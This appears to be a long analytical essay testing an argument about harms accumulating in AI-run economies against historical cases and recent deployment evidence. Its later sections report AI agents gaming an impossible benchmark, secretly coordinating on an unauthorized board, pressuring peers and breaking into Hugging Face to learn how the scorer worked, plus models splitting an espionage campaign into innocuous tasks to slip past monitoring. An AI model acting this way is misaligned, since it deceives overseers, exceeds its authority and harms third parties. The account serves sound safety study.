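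By 1970, American petrol contained about 2.2 grams of lead per gallon. The consumption and population figures in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* imply that Americans bought nearly a kilogram of lead per person that year. As with the pumps on the river, no single driver's share made a noticeable difference.

The wider harm was hard to see. In the 1970s, the US Centers for Disease Control set its threshold for concern at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, roughly the level at which children develop visible symptoms. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes how, in 1979, Herbert Needleman and other researchers measured the lead in the teeth of children who had no symptoms. Those with more lead did worse on intelligence tests and behaved worse at school. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*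 cites a later estimate that a rise from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre lowers a child's IQ by 7.4 points. In the late 1970s, nearly 80 percent of young American children had levels of 10 or above.

This is a problem for the claim that harms are easier to recognize than to predict. Although a villager can see that her well is dry, parents can't see that their daughter would have scored seven points higher without leaded petrol. To detect that harm, someone had to measure and compare large groups of children, which no driver or refiner had any reason to do.

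The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to start removing lead in 1975, about half a century after the deaths at Bayway. According to Angrand and colleagues, the agency acted because researchers had recognized that exhaust fumes were poisoning children, and because lead was destroying the catalytic converters that new cars needed to comply with a 1970 law on other pollutants. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90 percent between 1976 and 1995. Bans on lead in paint and plumbing may have helped, but the decline closely followed the amount of lead in petrol from year to year. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

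A limit on each unit can fail when the number of units grows, as happened in Mumbai. Between 1985 and 1995, the concentration of lead in India's petrol fell by about half, but people burned roughly twice as much of it, and blood lead in the city hardly changed.

A ban on one additive was eventually enough to fix the problem, without a full account of human values. But people can respond to such a ban by switching to another harmful substance. Angrand and colleagues warn that refiners could replace lead with manganese, which also damages the nervous system.

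### A price on sulphur

American acid rain was largely a side effect of an earlier attempt to reduce air pollution. In the 1970s, the government limited sulphur dioxide in the air near power stations. Electricity companies responded by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). The air near the power stations became cleaner, but the sulphur came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

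In 1990, Congress limited total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. From 1995, the 263 dirtiest generating units needed an allowance for each ton they emitted, and from 2000 the scheme covered about 3,200 units, with a long-term cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Companies could trade or save allowances. Nearly all of them complied, because instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously and companies had to pay \$2,000 for each ton their allowances didn't cover.

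Emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal-fired stations generated 25 percent more electricity. Each company could choose the cheapest way to cut its own emissions. Schmalensee and Stavins report that this saved between 15 and 90 percent of the cost of more rigid rules, depending on the rules used for comparison.

This is about as close as a real economy has come to the steel tax in the bread and cars example. The officials who designed the scheme wanted to save forests and lakes, which have recovered much more slowly than expected, but its main benefit turned out to be better human health. Later estimates put the scheme's annual benefits at \$59 billion to \$116 billion and its annual costs at \$0.5 billion to \$2 billion. Health accounts for more than 95 percent of the benefits, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles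 that damage people's lungs and hearts. Most of the evidence for this damage appeared only after the law had passed.

So an incomplete objective protected a value that nobody had put into it, because the same gas happened to cause both harms. Railway deregulation was another piece of luck. It had made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations further east, which accounts for about a third of the early reductions. Some unlisted effects are therefore gains, though the accumulation argument tends to treat them all as losses.

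An allowance permitted one ton of emissions anywhere, so its price also did not reflect how many people lived downwind. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, compared actual emissions in 2002 with what they would have been if every unit had used only its own allocated and saved allowances. Trading moved emissions from sparsely populated areas in the West to crowded ones in the East, which added \$2.1 billion of health damage, or 1.8 percent of the total. The researchers also estimate that the scheme cut costs by at least \$200 million that year compared with a uniform standard. But that estimate covers only 761 units and uses a different comparison, so they warn against subtracting the savings from the health damage to conclude that trading did net harm.

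Updating the objective proved harder than setting it. The health evidence justified a much lower cap, but the 1990 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to change it. The agency tried to tighten the limits through a new rule in 2005, but a court struck that rule down in 2008, partly because it allowed unlimited trading between states regardless of which states were downwind of the pollution. The price of an allowance fell from \$315 to \$115 in a day. Stricter rules for each state had reduced the price of the national allowances to 56 cents by 2012. People kept working to reduce pollution after the market they had built for that purpose collapsed, and emissions continued to fall, to 5.1 million tons in 2010.

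### Mortgages and the missing total

American mortgage lending before 2008 was a chain of narrow jobs. A broker found a borrower and earned a fee for each loan. A lender made the loan and soon sold it to a bank, which pooled it with thousands of others and sold investors securities that gave them a right to the repayments. The bank paid a rating agency to judge how safe each security was, and investors relied on the rating.

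The pooling worked by ranking investors. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and the senior investors lose money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the senior investors have about a 1 in 50 million chance of losing money.

Now suppose that house prices have a 10 percent chance of falling across the whole country. Each loan has a 32 percent chance of default if they fall and a 2 percent chance if they don't. The average is still 5 percent, because

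$$0.1 \times 0.32 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.05.$$

But the senior investors' chance of a loss is now about 1 in 10. An inspector who checked the loans one at a time would find the same risk in both cases. The danger comes from how the loans move together, which nobody whose job covers a single loan can see.

*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission Congress set up, found that the rating agency Moody's gave its highest grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities given that grade in 2006, 83 percent were eventually downgraded. By the time the report came out, about four million families had lost their homes, and household wealth had fallen by nearly \$11 trillion.

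The popular explanation that everyone passed the risk on, and so nobody cared about it, fits the brokers fairly well but not some of the largest banks, which had kept a great deal of the risk. Citigroup disclosed in November 2007 that it had \$55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, the kind made to borrowers with poor credit. The insurer AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on securities backed by these mortgages and needed a rescue of more than \$180 billion. Both firms had a strong financial reason to get the total right, but they seem to have trusted ratings and models that classed the senior securities as safe.

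Many people did notice that the loans themselves were bad. Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve, urged its chairman to examine subprime lenders more closely. Between January 2006 and June 2007, the company Clayton checked samples of loans for the banks that were buying them, and 28 percent failed to meet the lenders' own standards. The banks accepted 39 percent of those loans anyway. The Federal Reserve had the authority to restrict abusive mortgages from 1994, but it did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed.

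In 2010, Congress created a council of regulators to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. Congress also required firms that package loans to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, though regulators later exempted most standard mortgages. The council is the more interesting remedy because it makes someone responsible for watching the whole system.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about \$4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the level of the American stock market. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

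Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means many buyers. But much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program's rule allowed it to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response, even though the volume no longer reflected how many buyers there were.

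In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out \$1 trillion of market value, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). By 2:45 p.m., offers to buy E-mini contracts had dropped to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, and they were nearly back to normal by 3:08. The safeguard had been in place before the crash, and its rule was to pause trading if the next trades would move the price too far, whatever the cause.

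Shares did worse, because they trade on many exchanges at once. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in several companies, but orders went to exchanges that hadn't. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, notes that shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, so much of this damage could be undone.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every account that traded the contract and found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Over the four days, the combined net holdings of these firms and the other short-term traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. As with the reservation systems in San Francisco, an engineer might not have found a broken program.

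Working out the cause took much longer than stopping the crash. The regulators' final report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), came out almost five months later. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but people still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

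In June 2010, without waiting for agreement, the regulators approved five-minute trading halts on every exchange for any large company's shares that moved by 10 percent within five minutes. A system of price limits replaced these halts from 2013. On 24 August 2015, the limits set off nearly 1,300 halts, some of which made it harder for prices to recover, and the exchanges then had to revise the system.

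### Which conditions failed

The table compares the cases on the four conditions for correction: noticing the harm, tracing it, having authority over its cause and acting in time.

| Case | Noticed | Traced | Authority | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | Workers in the 1920s, children by the 1970s | By the 1970s | Used from 1975 | No, for children already exposed |
| Sulphur dioxide | Acid rain by the 1980s, most harm to health in the 1990s | To power stations | Used in 1990 | Partly, as lakes and forests recover slowly |
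| Mortgages | Bad loans by the early 2000s, total exposure in 2007 | Mostly after the losses | Held from 1994, broad rules in 2008 | No |
| Flash crash | Within minutes | Months later, still disputed | Built into the exchange | Mostly |

Tracing a harm to its cause matters less than it seemed, at least for harms that people can pause. The futures exchange stopped the crash by pausing trading for five seconds, without knowing the cause, and Congress cut deaths from fine particles while trying to save trout. This is encouraging for economies too complicated for anyone to understand. But a five-second halt in petrol sales would not have shown whether children recovered.

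The delays between noticing and acting did the most damage. Doctors knew in the 1920s that the additive could kill, and regulators had reports of bad mortgages for years. In both cases, the people who noticed had less influence than those who profited. The condition that "someone notices" is therefore too weak, because it matters who notices and whether they can prove it. Tooth samples and chimney monitors helped settle arguments that testimony alone had not.

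None of the remedies needed anything like a sovereign's knowledge of values. Each concerned one substance, one kind of loan or one kind of trade. On the evidence of these cases, the completeness claim looks too strong for any single harm. A weaker version survives, though, because people have to deal with many harms at once. If new harms appear at a rate $\lambda$ and each takes an average time $W$ to correct, then the number waiting for correction settles at

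$$L = \lambda W.$$

To take an invented example, a society that creates 2 serious new harms a year and takes 20 years to correct each one has 40 uncorrected harms at any time. If automation raised the rate to 20 a year and correction still took 20 years, it would have 400. A record of eventually correcting harms is therefore not enough, because people would have to correct them ten times faster to keep the total at 40.

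### States that don't need their taxpayers

All four corrections relied on governments that had some reason to care about the people affected. *Gradual Disempowerment* raised the possibility that states would lose this reason once they no longer needed people's work or taxes. The nearest thing to a test is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues, who take the idea from a 1987 book by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, write that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that a ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

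The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for the idea that low taxes and high public spending weaken demands for democracy. He also found signs that oil states spend more on their armed forces, which is a different explanation.

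In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the conclusion that oil makes countries less democratic. Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that statistical controls miss, and a country with a weak government may depend on oil *because* nothing else in its economy works. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using records that go back as far as 1800. On average, countries didn't become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If anything, they became slightly more democratic.

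Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross separated the periods in Haber and Menaldo's own data, oil was associated with less democracy in the later period. This is a good reply because the theory is about governments that receive the money. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, and most of the countries involved were already autocracies when the money arrived.

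That last point matters for a rich democracy that automates. Kevin Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009) found that nontax revenue makes both dictatorships and democracies more stable. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it still is. The research fits the view that such income entrenches whatever kind of government is already in place better than it fits the view that governments stop listening to citizens as soon as they can.

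Most of these studies also measure democracy, which isn't quite the same as responsiveness. Morrison found that dictatorships with more non-tax income spend more on social programmes. In Qatar and Kuwait, citizens receive generous public services although migrants, who have far fewer rights, do most of the work. This is the opposite of what we would expect if governments simply looked after the people whose labour they needed. Citizenship, family ties and the fear of revolt evidently also influence whom governments look after. However, these citizens depend on their rulers' continued goodwill and have few ways to insist on it.

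The evidence moderately supports Kulveit and colleagues. Government revenue that doesn't come from taxpayers has probably helped autocrats resist demands for democracy, at least since the 1970s, but there is little sign that it undoes existing democracies. Even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, so none of these studies can show what happens when a government needs nobody.

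### People in every job

The same difficulty limits what we can learn about AI from all of these cases. People filled almost every role in them, and the harms came to light partly because those people fell ill or their consciences troubled them. The first evidence against leaded petrol was that workers who made it went mad and died. If machines had done the mixing, the additive might have reached the market without that warning. A mortgage clerk may know a family that is about to lose its house, and she can refuse to sign, resign or talk to a journalist. Task-limited systems might report problems more reliably than frightened employees do, but only if someone has told them what counts as a problem or they have learned it in training.

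Nearly everything also happened at human speed. The mortgage boom took years to build, so regulators had plenty of time to act but failed to use it. Only the flash crash involved automated systems that outpaced the people in charge. It ended well partly because all trading in the E-mini went through one exchange, which had a switch to pause it. Trading in Accenture shares had no such switch, and an economy of AI systems that buy from one another in thousands of places would be more like the market for those shares.

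But replacing people doesn't necessarily make correction worse. People were present throughout the two worst cases, and some objected while there was still time to act. Clayton's reviewers flagged the bad loans, and the banks bought many of them anyway. An AI reviewer could have read every loan instead of a sample, but the same banks would have received its report and could have ignored it too.

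## What deployed AI systems show so far

Companies have handed enough work to AI systems to test parts of the accumulation argument outside the laboratory. These systems can't fully show what happens when machines make most of the decisions, and human economies can't show it either.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent had, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17 to 20 percent from December to early May, so adoption seems to have sped up since then.

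The Census Bureau's figures on AI use from before and after November 2025 can't be compared directly, because the Bureau stopped asking about AI in producing goods or services and began asking about AI in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, plots the two series separately. In the newer series, AI use rises with firm size, reaching 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees.

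Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI in late 2025, while about 41 percent of people said they used generative AI for work.

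The Census figure is low partly because it counts a corner shop and a large bank equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Some workers also use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it. The higher figures include a lot of light use. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

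AI agents, which can carry out multi-step jobs, are closer to the systems in the accumulation argument. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40 percent of respondents from organizations with annual revenues above \$1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. But an organization can be "scaling agents" in a single department. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, across all 1,719 responses, the share scaling agents was no higher than 12 percent in any business function, and was 3 percent in manufacturing.

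### Labour and decisions

The accumulation argument concerns decisions that people hand over to AI systems, but the surveys mostly measure use of any kind. A buyer who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to her tomato wholesaler hands over some labour, but she hands over a decision only if an agent chooses the wholesaler for her.

Most firms seem to be handing over labour rather than decisions. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66 percent of users relied on AI only to help with tasks, and 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. AI had led to job cuts at only 2 percent of firms. But job cuts don't reliably indicate who makes the decisions. A restaurant chain could let software choose all its suppliers without dismissing anyone. It could also dismiss half its typists and still make all its own decisions.

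Advice is harder to classify. In the same survey, 45 percent of firms using AI used it in strategy and business development. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had taken part in the bank's small-business programme. Among those using AI, the share who used it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 42 percent in 2026. These owners aren't typical of small businesses, so the trend matters more than the level. A survey would not distinguish owners who argue with a chatbot's plan and still make the decision themselves from those who adopt every plan it produces and have largely given up the decision.

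There is at least one decision that some companies gave to software years ago, which is how much to charge.

### Two petrol stations and a learning trap

Algorithms already set many prices on digital platforms. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of collusion among pricing algorithms from both simulations and real markets, including a 2024 study of Germany's retail petrol market by Stephanie Assad and other economists. Algorithmic pricing arrived in that market in 2017.

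To see how pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement, suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each can charge a high price or a low one. The table shows what the first station earns in a day.

| First station's price | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 10 |
| Low | 114 | 60 |

The low price earns more on any given day, whatever the rival does. But a learning program starts without this table. It has to try both prices and keep an average of what each one earns. Suppose that in its first 30 days it tries the low price four times, and on three of those days the rival happens to be trying the low price too. The low price then averages

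$$\frac{114 + 60 + 60 + 60}{4} = 73.5.$$

If the rival undercuts the program on only one of the other 26 days, the high price earns about 97 a day on average, so the program stops trying the low price. If the rival's program happens to get similar results, both stations settle on the high price and earn 100 a day. Either station could earn 114 by cutting its price, but neither program tries the low price again.

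Hadfield and Koh describe two explanations for how algorithms can collude without communicating or having any concept of a cartel. Abada and Lambin suggest that algorithms collude because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to experiment pushes prices back towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that trading algorithms can learn from random noise to avoid aggressive trades, after which they all trade cautiously.

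Real prices also change for other reasons, so it is hard to tell whether software has weakened competition. Comparing stations with and without nearby rivals can help. If the software only responds better to demand, margins should rise at isolated stations too. If margins rise only where neighbouring stations both use such software, weaker competition is the more likely cause.

Petrol pricing supports a small version of the direction claim, since separate programs can together push prices the same way without anyone ordering it. But the direction depends on how the programs learn, and a regulator who knew about petrol margins and little else could change it by requiring more experiments. Buyers' software could also push prices the other way. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shopping agents to compare more offers than people do, which could intensify competition. An economy with many programs of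 both kinds might have higher or lower prices than today's.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Hackers have already used the division of labour to get harmful work past an AI system's safeguards. Anderson describes how a group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude models in an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Claude divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless individually, and other copies of Claude carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring missed the campaign much as an inspector who checks mortgages one at a time misses the risk to the whole pool. The human hackers chose the goal, so the case supports the power claim but not the direction claim.

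In July 2026, a much larger group of agents formed a common aim that nobody had given them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages and ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

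Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark. They still tried to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their main motive was to find data showing how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

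The agents' reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". The LessWrong post of the *Brief independent investigation* says that at least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Anderson had found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

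### How far the agents combined

The incident is better evidence for the direction claim than Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy, whose members received one goal from a client. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, but METR describes some that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help others cheat. Other agents acted as recruiters and pressured those with little budget left.

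The group's work also continued beyond the limits of individual agents. The agent that started the board passed its work to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. While that second agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work traceable to the second agent. Anderson reports that OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board without realizing what it was, and that the agents eventually set up another.

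Even so, the limited duration of the agents' runs seems to have curbed the attack. Many runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once. It also notes that the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

The agents' common aim, passing a test, stayed narrow throughout. They looked for a general way to fool the scorer but didn't find one during the period METR studied. They reached some intermediate goals that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. But they also duplicated work and sometimes fell into conflict, and METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped them and how much it distracted them.

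Anderson expects future groups of this kind to have more ambitious goals. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help, so groups will tend to form around such goals. If people then shut groups down, the most persistent ones survive. In July, the agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, as his argument predicts. The prediction about ambition doesn't yet fit the evidence, which Anderson calls mixed.

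OpenAI had also weakened the safeguards for this test. Anderson notes that it deliberately switched off monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. The agents on the board weren't a random sample either, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents in the test used the board. The incident therefore shows that separate agents *can* combine, but it gives little idea of how often they would in ordinary use.

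Training may explain part of the agents' willingness to help. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role by making them more ready to defer to other agents. If so, companies could reduce the problem by training agents differently. But the problem may not be confined to OpenAI. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, though Anderson considers that case less serious.

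A rule against breaking into other companies' computers would have covered the attack, so neither the agents nor OpenAI needed a full account of human values to prevent it. The agents already understood that the attack was wrong but were unwilling to act on that knowledge, and the supervision that should have caught them failed. This supports the counterargument's emphasis on human correction, but such correction works only if someone is monitoring the agents.

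### A company that doubled its output

People can catch an AI system's mistakes only if they have time to look for them. The best evidence on whether they have that time comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got merged per month.

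The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and colleagues based their estimates on the 564 developers active for at least three months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools with colleagues' output in the same months. Their more cautious estimate of the gain is 1.46 times. Developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

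As output per developer rose and the company grew, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
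| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on a smaller share of pull requests but a larger number of them. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares apply to those 100, people commented on about 39 of them, compared with about 65 of the 310. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

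He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers ignored AI-written code specifically. When they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge. More likely, reviewers ran short of time for all code. Late in the period, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically, so it was then delegating decisions as well as labour.

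### What the reverted changes show

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. If weaker review let more faulty code through, this share should have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow their own AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks.

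This result supports the counterargument fairly well. The company tripled its volume of changes and moved much of its checking to machines without a sudden collapse in quality. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies have good reasons to control their own systems, since faulty software would have driven away the company's customers.

However, people reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. A flat reversal rate could mean that quality held up, or that fewer people were looking closely enough to find the faults. He and colleagues say that their measures cover a short period and miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. A two-week measure would also have missed the harm from lead in American petrol.

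The company's target also worked much like one of Christiano's proxy objectives, though with milder results. Researchers tested whether developers had inflated the count of pull requests by splitting their work into small pieces, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and developers had added features and bug fixes faster than routine changes. The count therefore still tracked real work. But it didn't measure the loss of human review, so an executive who looked only at the count would have seen unqualified success.

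A study of one company can't show what is typical. The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper limit than an average. They measured how much code people reviewed, not whether those people could still find errors in it.

### Review in AI research

Weak review matters more for code used to build AI systems, because a missed error could affect what those systems later do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and development from 224 organizations. By the end of the study period, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI writing. The true share is probably higher, since AI assistance doesn't always leave a trace.

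Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI writing, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But that gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it.

The review rate for contributors who ran whole fleets of agents fell below 30 percent. It was about 50 percent in early 2024, before they used these tools, which was already lower than the rate for others, so automation may have widened the gap without creating it. Still, the most automated work received the least human attention, which would worry someone who relies on people to supply the values the agents lack.

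Automated reviewers could fill some of the gap, as they did at He and colleagues' company. Their value depends on whether they make different mistakes from the systems that wrote the code. If one model writes a program that stores customers' addresses carelessly, a second copy of that model may miss the flaw. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family. Even a good automated reviewer checks only for problems its instructions or training cover, so people still have to find out what it overlooks.

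### What nobody has measured

No study has yet found an economy-wide optimizer made of AI systems, but few studies could have detected one. The adoption surveys don't record which systems trade with or instruct one another. Pricing studies examine one market at a time, and He and colleagues had access to only one company. To show that a whole economy tends toward a particular outcome, researchers would need to follow many systems across many firms and see whether they return to the same course after a disturbance.

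The absence of such a finding is also weak evidence against the accumulation argument at this stage. About a quarter of American businesses say they use AI, and most users seem to keep people in charge of the work, so even someone who fully accepted the argument would not expect to see its final stage yet. Current deployments are better suited to testing the argument's early steps, such as whether agents with separate jobs push in the same direction and whether people keep checking them.

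AI companies do little testing of how agents behave in groups before they release a model. Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in the companies' published safety documents, apart from some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5. In that evaluation, Vending Bench Arena, agents run competing businesses. It can reveal cartels and broken promises among a few sellers, but not what thousands of agents with different owners would do.

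Studying even one group of agents after the fact takes a lot of time and money. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had left most of their messages in one place, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. METR's team of three still needed six days on OpenAI's premises and about \$400,000 worth of computing credits to study roughly one week of activity. They had far too much to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.
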